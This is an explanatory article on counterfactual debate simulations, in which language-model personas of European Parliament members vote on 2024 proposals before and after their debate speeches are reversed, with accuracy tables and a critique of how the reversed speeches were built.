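# Counterfactual debate simulation: measuring how often simulated legislators change votes when the arguments change

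## What a counterfactual debate simulation is

A counterfactual debate simulation is an experiment on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write a response to a given text, called a prompt. Researchers prompt the model to act as a particular member of a parliament, include the speeches from the debate before a real vote, and ask for a vote. They do this for every member, then repeat the exercise with speeches rewritten to argue the opposite, and count how many simulated votes change. The rewritten speeches are called "counterfactual" because they represent a debate that never took place.

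*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) applied the method to 47 votes that the Parliament held in 2024. The final version appeared in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

### One vote, run twice

In one of the 47 votes, in April 2024, the Parliament adopted a directive that requires manufacturers to repair common household products, such as washing machines and smartphones, even after the legal guarantee has run out. According to the European Parliament's press release *Right to repair*, a repair under guarantee also extends the guarantee by a year, and manufacturers must supply spare parts at a reasonable price. The directive passed by 584 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions.

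In the debate, one supporter asked colleagues to imagine a mobile phone that stops working because of a minor fault. The speaker argued that the owner should be able to get it repaired even outside the two-year warranty, which would save the owner money, and expected the law to increase competition among repair businesses. Kreutner and colleagues had a language model use the same material to write a speech about the same provisions with the opposite verdict. The invented speaker praises the aim of reducing waste but fears that the extra year of warranty will burden small repair firms, weaken competition and raise costs for consumers.

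Kreutner and colleagues print a sample prompt for simulating Charles Goerens, a member from Luxembourg. It opens with a persona, a description of the politician the model is to act as, which gives his name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and political group in the Parliament. For the repair vote, such a prompt would continue with the proposal's title and the speeches of the groups' representatives, without speakers' names or party labels, and end with an instruction to answer FOR, AGAINST or ABSTENTION. For the second run, the replay, the researchers replace the real speeches with the reversed ones and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the answer is FOR in the first run and AGAINST in the second, that is one changed vote. The vote-change rate is the share of all simulated votes that differ between the two runs.

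With the real speeches, the most accurate version of the simulation produced a majority for the repair law in every political group, as happened in the chamber. Kreutner and colleagues published the replay's changes by group and by policy area, not by individual law, so there is no separate replay figure for the repair law.

### Two prompts, not one conversation

A "change" here is a difference between two votes by the same persona, each cast in a separate run with a different debate. The second prompt contains the persona, the title, the speeches and the answer format, but nothing about an earlier vote, and the model carries no memory from one run to the other. So a simulated Goerens who backed the law in the first run is not reconsidering that vote when he hears the objections in the second. A fair human comparison would be two identical copies of a legislator, each sent into a different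 debate.

In a conversation, the model's first answer would stay in the text it responds to and could affect its next answer. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), a study from the South Korean universities KAIST and Seoul National University, had agents, language models that each play one participant, deliberate as Korean citizens. The agents often changed position, but they did so about as often when they could not see one another's contributions, and restating their starting positions sharply reduced the movement. A shift during a simulated conversation is therefore weak evidence that anyone's argument caused it.

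A replay avoids one of these complications because it has no starting position to restate. The other has a counterpart in replays, called rerun noise. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same persona given the same speeches can vote FOR on one run and AGAINST on the next. The vote changes measured in a replay include this noise along with any effect of the arguments.

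### Votes and groups in the European Parliament

To check the first run against reality, researchers need to know how each legislator actually voted. Most votes leave no such record. Under the European Parliament's *Rule 194* (2025), a show of hands is the normal procedure. In a roll-call vote, the minutes list every member's choice by name, but these votes take place only when enough members request them, according to HowTheyVote.eu, a website that compiles the Parliament's voting data.

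A member of the European Parliament (MEP) can vote for, vote against or abstain in a roll call. Abstaining is a deliberate choice, unlike being absent, but it normally doesn't affect the result, because under Rule 194 only votes for and against count unless the EU treaties require a specific majority. Kreutner and colleagues kept all three choices and left out members who did not vote, since the records don't include reasons for absences.

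MEPs are elected through national parties, but in the Parliament they form European groups, which are alliances of like-minded parties from different countries. A group needs at least 23 members from at least seven member states, according to the European Parliament's *Seats by political group*. Members who belong to no group are called "non-attached", or NI after the French *non-inscrits*. The group line is the position that most of a group's members take on a proposal. MEPs do not always follow it, because their national party, which controls whether they can stand again, may want something else.

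The table lists the groups of early 2024 from left to right, in the order Kreutner and colleagues use, though they note that the order does not hold on every issue. Seats and agreement rates come from Bernard and Corlin (2024), in *Review of the 9th Legislature of the European Parliament*, and the votes on the repair law come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Common rules promoting the repair of goods*.

| Group | Short name | Seats, May 2024 | Agreement within the group, 2019–2024 | Repair law: for / against / abstained |
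|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | GUE/NGL | 37 | 81% | 28 / 0 / 0 |
| Socialists and Democrats | S&D | 140 | 87% | 126 / 0 / 0 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | Greens/EFA | 72 | 91% | 66 / 0 / 0 |
| Renew Europe (liberals) | Renew | 102 | 84% | 93 / 0 / 0 |
| European People's Party (Christian democrats) | EPP | 177 | 83% | 150 / 0 / 0 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | ECR | 68 | 75% | 52 / 2 / 3 |
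| Identity and Democracy | ID | 59 | 60% | 39 / 0 / 9 |
| Non-attached members | NI | 50 | 38% | 30 / 1 / 2 |

Kreutner and colleagues class GUE/NGL as far left, and ECR and ID as far right. Agreement among members is lowest in ECR and ID and among the non-attached. So even before the model receives any speeches, a persona that names the Greens gives a better clue to the likely vote than one that names ID.

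All 47 votes took place in this outgoing Parliament. *Size of political groups in the European Parliament* (EPRS, 2024), a chart from the Parliament's research service, shows that after the June 2024 election ID was no longer among the groups and two new ones had appeared, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations. Any findings about ID in the study therefore concern a group that no longer exists. The Parliament now has eight groups. The EPP holds 185 of the 720 seats and the Patriots hold 86, according to Müller's *European Parliament seat projection (December 2026)* (2026).

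### From vote prediction to simulated legislators

Researchers were predicting roll-call votes decades before they used language models to simulate legislators. The classic tool is the ideal point model, which uses past votes to place each legislator and each bill as points on one or more ideological scales. In 2011 Gerrish and Blei added the texts of the bills, and later models added speeches, tweets, campaign donors and co-sponsorship records. These methods can be accurate, but they usually need a long voting record, which a newly elected member does not have. The classic model also gives each legislator a fixed position that does not change when the arguments in a debate change.

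Language models made it possible to give a simulated legislator something to react to. In an early attempt from June 2024, *Simulating The U.S. Senate*, Baker and Azher (2024) built agents for six members of the US Senate's intelligence committee and had them debate the war in Ukraine over several rounds. Partway through, they introduced a perturbation, fresh intelligence that Russia was about to overrun the country. Agents that had hesitated, including the one playing Senator Ron Wyden, then agreed to an emergency aid package with oversight provisions.

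That resembles a counterfactual test, with two large differences. The change was news about the world, whereas a replay keeps the facts the same and reverses the arguments that speakers base on them. The agents also remembered the discussion, so their shift happened within one continuing conversation. Baker and Azher judged the shift by reading the exchanges. They also asked a high-school government teacher and a former congressional staffer to rate how believable the simulations were, and the average scores ranged from 6.4 to 8.1 out of 10. They did not systematically compare the outcomes with what real senators did.

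*Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) compared simulated votes with real ones for 432 members of the US House of Representatives. Each prompt described a legislator's background, district, sponsored bills and a sample of 20 past votes. The model then reasoned about the bill from three angles: the legislator's own judgement, the voters' wishes and the party leadership's position. Simulated leaders voted first, and the prompts for everyone else included the leaders' votes. When only a fifth of the data was available for training, the best version predicted 91.8% of votes correctly, against 86.5% for the best older method. With three fifths available, the lead shrank to less than half a percentage point.

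Li and colleagues also altered their inputs to find out what the predictions depended on. Accuracy fell to 80.7% when they removed the stage in which leaders vote first. It fell only to 90.1% when they swapped the names of legislators with differing stances to see whether the model was just recalling famous politicians. These tests changed who the legislator was and whose votes the legislator knew about, but not the arguments, because the prompts contained no debate. To test for rerun noise, they also ran 50 combinations of legislator and bill 20 times each with unchanged prompts, and a few of the votes varied.

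Kreutner and colleagues extended the approach from a two-party chamber to one with seven groups and included the debate itself in the prompt. Their simulation reached a weighted F1, an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, of 0.793. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) places their work in the same line of research as Political Actor Agent. Newer projects have mostly taken up other tasks. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), itself a simulation of coalition talks, describes one benchmark in which models draft consensus texts from 2,225 European Parliament records and another in which they predict votes in the UN Security Council.

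### Why the researchers reversed the speeches

The prompt included speeches because the model needed to know what each proposal was about, and the title alone could be as brief as "Driving licenses". The legislative texts were too long for the models, and official press releases focused on the benefits. Speeches from all the groups seemed to provide a more balanced summary.

Llama3-70B, the Meta model behind the most accurate simulation, classified nearly 67% of the speeches as favourable to the proposal and about 32% as opposed. The simulated MEPs also voted FOR more often than the real ones had. The favourable speeches may have caused this, so Kreutner and colleagues reversed the speeches to find out, and to see whether speeches or personas influenced the votes more. With reversed speeches, the surplus of FOR votes became a slight surplus of AGAINST votes.

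Simulated members of GUE/NGL, ECR and ID changed their votes much more often than those of S&D, Renew and the Greens, who rarely changed theirs. The changes were largest for personas whose voting differed most from that of the default model, which is the same model without a persona.

Kreutner and colleagues suggested that the model has difficulty maintaining views far from its own political lean, so opposing arguments sway it more easily in those roles. That may be right, but they originally designed the replay to deal with lopsided speeches, and it reverses every speech, including the critical ones. A debate with two thirds of its speeches in favour becomes one with two thirds against, while an evenly split debate stays evenly split. If few votes change in an evenly split debate, the model may be resisting the new arguments, or it may have received much the same balance of opinion twice.

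## Building the simulated parliament and testing its original votes

Kreutner and colleagues first ran the simulation with the real speeches and checked the simulated votes against the Parliament's records. If those votes differed greatly from the legislators' real votes, a replay would be hard to interpret.

### Choosing the votes

The dataset contains the 2024 roll-call votes that had both an official press release and a debate devoted to that subject alone, which were treated as signs of an important decision. There were 47 such votes, three of them on resolutions the Parliament had initiated itself. In these roll calls, 710 MEPs cast 27,770 individual votes, or about 590 per proposal.

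The rule is easy to repeat, but it affects which votes enter the sample. It excluded the votes on the EU's migration and asylum package because the Parliament held one joint debate on the whole package and did not publish a separate press release for each vote. The environment committee handled 16 of the 47 proposals, some of them jointly with other committees. About 77% of the individual votes were FOR, 17% were AGAINST and 6% were abstentions, so a model can look fairly accurate by voting FOR nearly every time.

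### Describing the legislators

Kreutner and colleagues tried two kinds of persona. The first was the short list of attributes in the Goerens prompt. Some MEPs changed party or group during the year, so the researchers used each member's affiliation at the time of the vote.

For the second kind, Llama3-70B summarised the member's English Wikipedia article. The summary for Goerens adds that he studied agricultural science, served as a minister, sits on the development committee and wants the United Kingdom to have associate membership of the EU. Such details might help a model predict his view of a proposal. The attribute list, in contrast, lets researchers remove one item at a time and see how much the predictions depend on it.

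### Describing the proposals

Kreutner and colleagues used speeches by the groups' representatives to describe each proposal, partly because official summaries focus on the benefits and could push every persona towards voting FOR. They also drew on the political scientist Nils Ringe's theory that a group's policy experts work out a position and their colleagues then adopt it. If MEPs decide this way, the experts' speeches reasonably approximate what the other members know about a proposal.

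The speeches average nearly 1,500 characters each and make up most of the prompt. The researchers translated the speeches with Google Translate, shuffled them and removed the speakers' identities. They also replaced the names of politicians, parties and groups in the speeches with placeholders. Otherwise, a Green persona could find the speech labelled "Greens" and vote the same way.

Neither step works perfectly. In the repair debate, a remark about saving citizens money was translated as saving "in citizens' portfolios", presumably meaning their wallets. A speech can also reveal its origin without naming a party. In the sample prompt about hate crime, one speaker refers to "us from the former Eastern Bloc" and another attacks a "disguised wokist offensive". A model trained on a lot of political text may be able to guess where in the chamber such a speech came from. This matters for the replay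 too, because a persona that follows its own group's speech in the first run may follow the reversed version in the second.

### Asking for a vote

The prompt ends by asking the model either to write out its reasons and then vote, or only to vote. Kreutner and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 0.6. At zero, a model nearly always picks the most likely next word. The researchers ran every prompt three times, which produced 83,310 answers for each version of the simulation and somewhat reduced the effect of random variation between runs.

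They tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, which they call Llama3-70B and Llama3-8B, and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Qwen-72B and Qwen-7B. The number before each "B" is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. They also tried Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini but dropped it after it broke the answer format in 717 of 1,632 attempts.

The personas' written reasons often sound convincing even when their votes are wrong. In the simulation of the Nature Restoration Law, a persona from the Irish party Sinn Féin rejected the claim that the law would harm farmers and voted FOR, while the real MEP voted AGAINST. Kreutner and colleagues warn that these reasons may misrepresent how the model reached its vote, so they are poor evidence of what persuaded a persona.

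A full simulation with Llama3-70B took about 81 hours on two high-end graphics processors when the model wrote reasons for its votes, and about 18 hours when it only voted. To save computing time, the researchers used the vote-only format when they later replayed the debates with personas, so the original votes for the replay are slightly less accurate than the study's best ones.

### How accurate the original votes were

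Kreutner and colleagues scored the simulations by weighted F1. For a single category such as AGAINST, precision is the share of the model's AGAINST votes that match the record, and recall is the share of the real AGAINST votes that the model reproduced. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The weighted score is the average F1 over the three categories, weighted by how common each category is. A program that always answers FOR has a precision of 0.77 for FOR, because 77% of the real votes were FOR, and a recall of 1. That gives an F1 of 0.87 for FOR and zero for the other two categories. Multiplying 0.87 by the 77% weight gives about 0.67. The study's exact figure is 0.666, which a useful simulation has to beat.

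Llama3-70B scored highest, at 0.793, when it had attribute personas and wrote out its reasons. Qwen-72B scored 0.789 in the same set-up, but Qwen-7B scored only 0.670, barely above the score for always voting FOR.

The researchers also ran a more demanding comparison that used no simulated legislators. They trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on 15,389 speeches from 2021 to 2023, each labelled with the speaker's actual vote. BERT then classified each group representative's speech on a 2024 proposal as for or against, and the researchers assigned that position to the entire group. This spokesperson rule scored 0.762 with BERT and 0.755 with Llama3-70B, which had no special training for the task.

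The table compares the BERT version with Llama3-70B's attribute personas, group by group.

| Group | Always FOR | Spokesperson rule (BERT) | Personas, with written reasons | Personas, vote only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUE/NGL | 0.521 | 0.615 | 0.711 | 0.671 |
| S&D | 0.909 | 0.903 | 0.924 | 0.911 |
| Greens/EFA | 0.768 | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.804 |
| Renew | 0.901 | 0.892 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| EPP | 0.762 | 0.823 | 0.804 | 0.792 |
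| ECR | 0.283 | 0.536 | 0.592 | 0.529 |
| ID | 0.135 | 0.454 | 0.529 | 0.560 |
| Non-attached | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.596 | 0.569 |
| All members | 0.666 | 0.762 | 0.793 | 0.772 |

Kreutner and colleagues conclude that the models predict centre-left and progressive groups best and groups at the edges of the spectrum worst. The scores support this, but real members of S&D and Renew voted FOR so often that always answering FOR (first column) already scores above 0.9 for both groups. The personas add very little to the score for S&D and nothing for Renew. They add most for ID and ECR, where the final scores are still low.

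The spokesperson rule also accounts for about three quarters of the best simulation's improvement over always voting FOR. The rule has an advantage over the personas because it uses information about which group each speech came from, but it assigns FOR to all non-attached members because they have no spokesperson. Even with that handicap, it scores only 0.010 below the vote-only simulation, which the replay starts from. Much of what looks like knowledge of individual legislators could come from working out which side each group is on.

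The best simulation predicted the group line correctly in 86.3% of cases. Personas from GUE/NGL tended to be too favourable to proposals about Ukraine and to digital projects that collect citizens' data. For example, the group's real line on the Ukraine Facility, an aid programme, was AGAINST, but the simulated line was FOR. Personas from ECR were too favourable to environmental laws.

Llama3-70B almost never abstained. The best Qwen version abstained more often, but only 13% of its abstentions matched the record, and it found less than 10% of the real ones. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that this is partly because hardly any speeches are neutral, and partly because a simulated MEP has no coalition to keep together and no party leadership to fear. A real MEP whose European group and national party disagree may abstain to avoid offending either. With so few abstentions, the simulation is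 close to a choice between for and against, so a persona whose support weakens is unlikely to switch to abstaining.

The weighted score can also hide improvements in rarer votes. With Wikipedia personas and no written reasons, Qwen-7B voted FOR 95.1% of the time and correctly identified only 19 abstentions. With written reasons, it voted FOR 83.7% of the time, correctly identified 199 abstentions and did better on AGAINST votes. Its overall score still fell from 0.712 to 0.697 because it became less accurate on FOR votes, which are much more common.

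### Which parts of the persona matter

The MEPs are all public figures, so a model's training data may include information about them. To see how much the rest of the persona contributes, Kreutner and colleagues gave Llama3-8B only the name, then the name with one other attribute, then the full persona. They used the smaller model to save computing time.

| Persona contains | Weighted F1, all members | Weighted F1, ID only |
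|---|---|---|
| Name and age | 0.674 | 0.210 |
| Name only | 0.681 | 0.222 |
| Name and gender | 0.682 | 0.224 |
| Name and birthplace | 0.683 | 0.241 |
| Name and country | 0.684 | 0.208 |
| Name and European group | 0.718 | 0.302 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 | 0.441 |
| All attributes | 0.728 | 0.411 |

Political affiliation accounts for nearly all of the persona's predictive performance. The national party alone scores within 0.006 of the full persona, and for ID it scores higher. This agrees with political scientists' view that MEPs answer first to their national party. It also fits ID's voting record, since the group's parties often voted differently from one another.

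Prompting with only an MEP's name predicts votes barely better than always guessing FOR, but the name does give the model some information. From names alone, Llama3-8B mentioned the correct European group at least once for 150 of the 653 MEPs who belonged to one. The rate was 55% for the Greens and under 9% for ID. Simulated MEPs therefore draw on background knowledge that is not in the prompt, and the amount differs by group.

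Even with the attributes added, simulated members of the same national party did not all vote the same way. Their votes varied slightly less than in reality, with a median variance of 0.11 compared with 0.13.

### How the models vote without a persona

Kreutner and colleagues gave the default models the same real speeches and only the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. Llama3-70B and Qwen-72B voted FOR on 43 of the 47 proposals, and Llama3-8B on 46. Qwen-7B voted FOR on 39, abstained on five and voted AGAINST on three. The first three models came closest to the group lines of S&D and Renew, and Qwen-7B came closest to the Greens.

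The researchers see this as the progressive, centre-left lean that many earlier studies have found in language models. But S&D and Renew supported almost everything, so a model that votes FOR on almost everything will resemble them whatever its politics. It is hard to separate a political lean from a general tendency to vote FOR using these 47 votes alone.

Other parliaments provide better evidence of a political lean. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models without personas vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They left out the motions' introductions, which often contain persuasive language. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing conservative and far-right ones. The researchers then attributed the same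 motions to different parties. Support tended to fall when the supposed sponsor was on the right, particularly with Llama3-8B and the GPT models. A general tendency to vote FOR would not produce that difference.

The usual explanation for the leftward lean is the last stage of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites earlier findings that models start near the political centre and move left during this stage.

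Yet his own experiment suggests that the lean depends on the question. On a Swiss election questionnaire, 66 models gave centre-left answers. Eight leading models then voted on 48 real Swiss referendums after reading the government's short summary of each proposal. They mostly agreed with centrist and centre-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which way it leaned on the referendums. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 and Mistral on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

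A default lean found in one model on one set of questions may not carry over to another model or another set of questions. Some models in Barmettler's test tended to reject changes, while the Llama models in the European Parliament test approved nearly everything. Checking whether a persona is far from the model's own position therefore requires measuring that position on the same proposals, with the same speeches.

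### What happens without the speeches

The default model and the persona's party already explain so much that the speeches may add little. Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) examined what speeches contribute in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, using EuroParlVote, which links about 22,000 European Parliament speeches to 969 roll-call votes. Their model is given one MEP's speech, which often reveals how the MEP voted, and predicts that vote. In Kreutner and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, a persona is given other people's speeches and usually represents an MEP who did not speak in the debate.

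The test set has 774 FOR votes, 774 AGAINST votes and no abstentions, so guessing gets about half right. With the speech, OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted 84.2% of votes correctly. When the researchers removed the speech and left only the topic and the speaker's gender, GPT-4o and Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, both answered FOR almost every time, and their accuracy fell to 50.4% and 50.1% respectively.

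The fall is large partly because the remaining prompt contained no name, party or group, so it had almost nothing to distinguish one MEP from another. A persona that included a national party would probably do better than chance even without speeches, but this experiment did not test one.

Yang and colleagues also changed the stated gender while leaving the speech alone, which is a small counterfactual test of the persona. Swapping every speaker's gender lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 83.9% to 83.8%. Mistral-large's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 73.5% with swapped genders, and to 70.6% when the prompt described every speaker as female. These changes in accuracy may understate how many individual votes changed, because a vote that becomes correct cancels out one that becomes wrong.

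In the same data, GPT-4o correctly predicted 86% of ID members' votes from their own speeches, compared with 66% for the Greens. Kreutner and colleagues' simulation was instead more accurate for the Greens than for ID. The models and test sets differ, but one plausible explanation is that language models can recognise a far-right position when an MEP states it but have more trouble inferring it from the MEP's party and a mixed debate.

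In *ParlAI Vote*, a website built on EuroParlVote, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined the explanations three models gave for wrong predictions about ECR and ID. The models often treated a phrase such as "national sovereignty" as a sign of an AGAINST vote and "climate" as a sign of a FOR vote, regardless of the argument. They also mistook hostile criticism for a wish to improve the proposal, and tended to choose FOR when unsure. A replay could produce the same errors, because a reversed speech may keep many of the original's keywords.

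EuroParlVote also suggests how much translation can reduce accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.2% with speeches in their original languages to 76.4% with versions from Google's translation service. Kreutner and colleagues used translation because their models did not support most of the Parliament's languages. Researchers whose model supports those languages could use the originals.

### Running the test on newer models

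The four models in the main study date from 2024, and no one appears to have published a rerun with current ones. In the closest recent work, Barmettler's models had no personas, and *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) deals with politicians' ideology rather than their reactions to a debate.

Some evidence suggests that newer models do not automatically make better personas. On the day of a British by-election in June 2026, researchers had six leading models vote as 42,265 synthetic residents of the Makerfield constituency. Four of the six predicted a win for Reform UK, according to the University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* (2026). Labour's Andy Burnham won by a wide margin. The test simulated voters rather than legislators, but the models could not have learned the result in training because they voted before it was known.

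Kreutner and colleagues chose Llama because Meta gives a cutoff date for its training data that falls before the first vote, on 16 January 2024. A current model tested on the original 47 votes would not have that safeguard. Alibaba has not published a cutoff date for Qwen2.5. The researchers thought leakage (the answers already being in the training data) was unlikely because Qwen did slightly worse than Llama. That is weak evidence, since a less capable model could score slightly worse even if it remembered some of the answers.

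Even a reliable cutoff does not rule out partial leakage, because a model may have read about earlier votes on similar proposals. For example, the European Parliament voted on its negotiating position for the AI Act in June 2023, nine months before the final vote.

Leakage would distort both the first run and the replay. Suppose a newer model has learned that ECR opposed a certain law. It can then predict AGAINST without using the speeches, which raises its accuracy in the first run. In the replay, it may repeat the vote it learned, whatever arguments the new speeches contain. That would lower the vote-change rate and make the model seem less responsive to arguments than it would be on an unfamiliar proposal.

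The safest solution is to use votes held after the model's cutoff. Researchers could copy a check from *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of how well language models infer race from names. The study compares accuracy on people who joined a public voter register before and after each model's cutoff, leaving out the month just after it as a buffer. Haiku, an Anthropic model with training data up to July 2025, was 82.6% accurate for the earlier group and 81.5% accurate for 675 later registrants. The training data of a model with that cutoff could include coverage of all 47 of the European Parliament votes.

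The comparison needs more care with parliamentary votes because later votes might be harder to predict. Running Llama3-70B on both sets would help, since neither should be in its training data. If both models do worse on the later votes, those votes are probably harder. If only the newer model does worse, leakage is the more likely cause.

Researchers would also need many proposals. Barmettler made a similar comparison, but two of his models had only eight referendums held after their release. One model's agreement with the popular result fell from 75% to 62.5%, but with eight referendums, one changed answer moves the figure by 12.5 points. Hundreds of MEPs vote on each European proposal, but they vote largely in blocs, so the number of proposals still limits what researchers can learn.

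The data for such a rerun are easy to get. HowTheyVote.eu publishes free-to-use voting records an hour after a vote, according to its slides for FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference. Its pages for recent votes, such as *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, link to the official press release, so researchers could apply much the same selection rule. Kreutner and colleagues have published their code and personas. Researchers would need to give the personas new parties and groups and, if they use Wikipedia, take the version of each article from before the vote.

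Comparing the results by group would be harder because ID no longer exists, although the German research institute SWP describes the Patriots for Europe as nearly identical to it. Alternative for Germany, which ID had expelled, co-founded a separate group, Europe of Sovereign Nations. With these two new groups and ECR, the radical and far right's share of seats rose from 17% to 25%, according to Political Capital's *Cracks in the façade of Europe’s right-wing unity*. If newer models have the same difficulty with these parties as the older ones, that alone could lower overall accuracy.

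Alliances have also shifted, which could make a rerun more informative. In November 2025 the EPP voted with the Patriots, Europe of Sovereign Nations and ECR to pass a package on companies' sustainability obligations (Jacques Delors Institute, 2026). The *Financial Times* described the vote as the centre right and far right uniting to undermine green rules. In the 2024 sample, a progressive lean and a habit of approving proposals usually lead to the same vote. A package like this one could distinguish the two, because a default model that approves everything would vote FOR, while one with a progressive lean would be more likely to vote AGAINST.

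## Writing the counterfactual speeches and checking them

Kreutner and colleagues produced the reversed speeches with Llama3-70B, the same model that cast the votes, and then had volunteers check a sample.

### The rewriting prompt

Kreutner and colleagues gave Llama3-70B one speech at a time, along with the proposal's title. In a single prompt, they told the model to label the speech as for, against or neutral, then write a new speech with the opposite stance, or another neutral one if the original was neutral. They also told it to "only use arguments and information that appear in the given speech". Processing all the speeches took about 100 hours on two graphics processors.

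That restriction should keep new facts out of the debate. Otherwise a persona might change its vote because of, say, a cost estimate that nobody had raised in the chamber. But the restriction is hard to follow, because a speech in favour of a law usually contains few arguments against it. The model has to draw different conclusions from the same facts, and if the facts don't support any, it must either invent an objection or write a weak speech.

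A labelling mistake also carries over into the rewrite. If the model labels a sarcastic attack as praise, the "opposite" speech it writes will be another attack. The labels seem fairly reliable overall, since the spokesperson rule predicted MEPs' votes almost as well with Llama3-70B's labels as with BERT's.

### What changed in the repair speech

The repair law is one of two examples that Kreutner and colleagues print in full.

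| | Real speech | Reversed speech |
|---|---|---|
| Extra year of warranty after a first repair | A benefit of the law | A possible source of "unintended consequences" |
| New one-year warranty on repair work | A benefit of the law | The same |
| Competition among repairers | Will increase | May fall, because small firms might struggle to comply |
| Cost to consumers | Lower, because they can repair instead of replacing | Higher, because firms pass on their costs |
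| Spare parts, technical documents, cross-border repairs | Easier to obtain | Not mentioned |
| Length | About 195 words | About 130 words |

The model kept the topics of competition and consumer savings, and it kept both warranties almost word for word. But it invented the reasons for opposing them. Nothing in the original suggests that small firms would struggle or that manufacturers would raise prices.

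The European Parliament's summary of the adopted law gives little support to the objection about small firms. The duty to repair falls on manufacturers, and they may not stop independent repairers from using second-hand or compatible parts that meet legal requirements. The objection about prices is a forecast that a real opponent could reasonably make.

The real speaker may have answered the first objection. The speech closely matches one by Beata Mazurek, who followed the law for the ECR, as reported in the ECR Group's *Right to repair will benefit everyone in the EU*. There she calls independent repair services key to reducing the cost of repairs. The machine translation appears to have reduced this passage to a few garbled words, "longer use authorized point", so Llama3-70B wrote its objection without access to the argument that best answers it. The speech probably concerned an earlier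 version of the law, because the ECR Group gives the result of the vote that followed as 590 to 15, while the April 2024 result was 584 to 3.

The tone also changed. The real speaker uses "will" six times, mostly to promise benefits. The reversed speech says that problems "may" or "might" arise, praises the law's aims and ends by urging caution, but never asks colleagues to reject it. It is also in fluent English, while the translated original is hard to follow in places. A persona in the replay therefore receives a speech that takes the opposite position and is also shorter, milder and better written.

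The other published pair, on the AI Act, has a different problem. The real speaker supports the act partly because it relies on quality standards for general-purpose AI instead of bans or a high-risk classification. The invented speaker wants the high-risk classification and opposes the act as too lenient. That might persuade a persona whose party wants strict rules, but one whose party dislikes regulation could take it as a reason to vote FOR. Most laws can be attacked from more than one side, and the prompt did not specify which one to use. The reversed speech also repeats the original's warning about facial recognition in public spaces instead of reversing it.

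### What the volunteers checked

Three volunteers rated one randomly chosen reversed speech for each of the 47 proposals. They received the same introductory sentence as the model and decided which stance the speech took. By majority vote, they judged that 43 of the 47 speeches (about 91%) took the intended stance.

Kreutner and colleagues also report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.800. This statistic measures how far several raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

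κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs who chose the same label, averaged over all the speeches. Chance agreement depends on how common each label is. Suppose the volunteers labelled 67% of the speeches as against, 32% as for and 1% as neutral. Two people choosing labels at random in those proportions would agree 0.67² + 0.32² + 0.01² ≈ 55% of the time. A kappa of 0.800 would then mean the volunteers agreed about 0.55 + 0.80 × 0.45 = 91% of the time.

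Kappa shows that the raters agreed with one another, but they could still have been wrong. *Truth or Twist?* (2025), a study of how to judge machine-written counterfactuals, reports that in one case human annotators judged every rewrite in one dataset to have changed its label. The study suggests that inserted keywords strongly influenced them. Phrases such as "I must express my concerns" make the repair speech easy to label as critical, even if its arguments are weak.

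The sample was also small. With 43 successes out of 47, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 80% to 97%. The debates seem to have had six or seven speeches each, so the volunteers read roughly one reversed speech in seven. Kreutner and colleagues do not report which four speeches failed, or whether they kept their old stance or became neutral. If the failures were concentrated in a few sensitive topics, votes on those topics would look more stable than they should.

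The volunteers did not rate how convincing the speeches were, check their facts or compare their length and style with the originals. Kreutner and colleagues note that length, rather than stance, might explain a changed vote, and they call for more controlled experiments. The reversed AI Act speech is more than a quarter shorter than the original. If that is typical, personas in the replay have much less information about each proposal and may rely more on their party or on the model's default lean.

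### How much the balance of the debate changed

Let *f* and *a* be the shares of original speeches for and against the proposals, about 67% and 32%, and let *s* be the share of rewrites that succeed. If every failed rewrite keeps its old stance, the share of speeches against the proposal in the replay is:

*s* × *f* + (1 − *s*) × *a* = (43/47 × 67%) + (4/47 × 32%) ≈ 64%

The majority changes in the replay, but about 35% of the speeches are still in favour, so a persona inclined to vote FOR can still find support for its position. An unchanged vote therefore doesn't prove that the model resisted unanimous opposition.

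The rise in the share of critical speeches simplifies to *s* × (*f* − *a*). It is about 32 percentage points for the average debate and zero for an evenly split one. The sample's only employment committee proposal, on exposure limits for lead and other substances, had 83% of its speeches in favour, which would match five out of six. If the sixth speech was critical, the share against rose by about 60 points, nearly twice the average.

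Researchers who compare vote changes across topics should therefore calculate this figure for every debate.

### Which speeches to reverse and who should write them

The table applies the same success rate to four possible designs, one of which reverses every speech. Neutral speeches make up the remaining 1%.

| Speeches reversed | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 32% |
| All | 35% | 64% |
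| Only the favourable ones | 6% | 93% |
| Only the critical ones | 96% | 3% |

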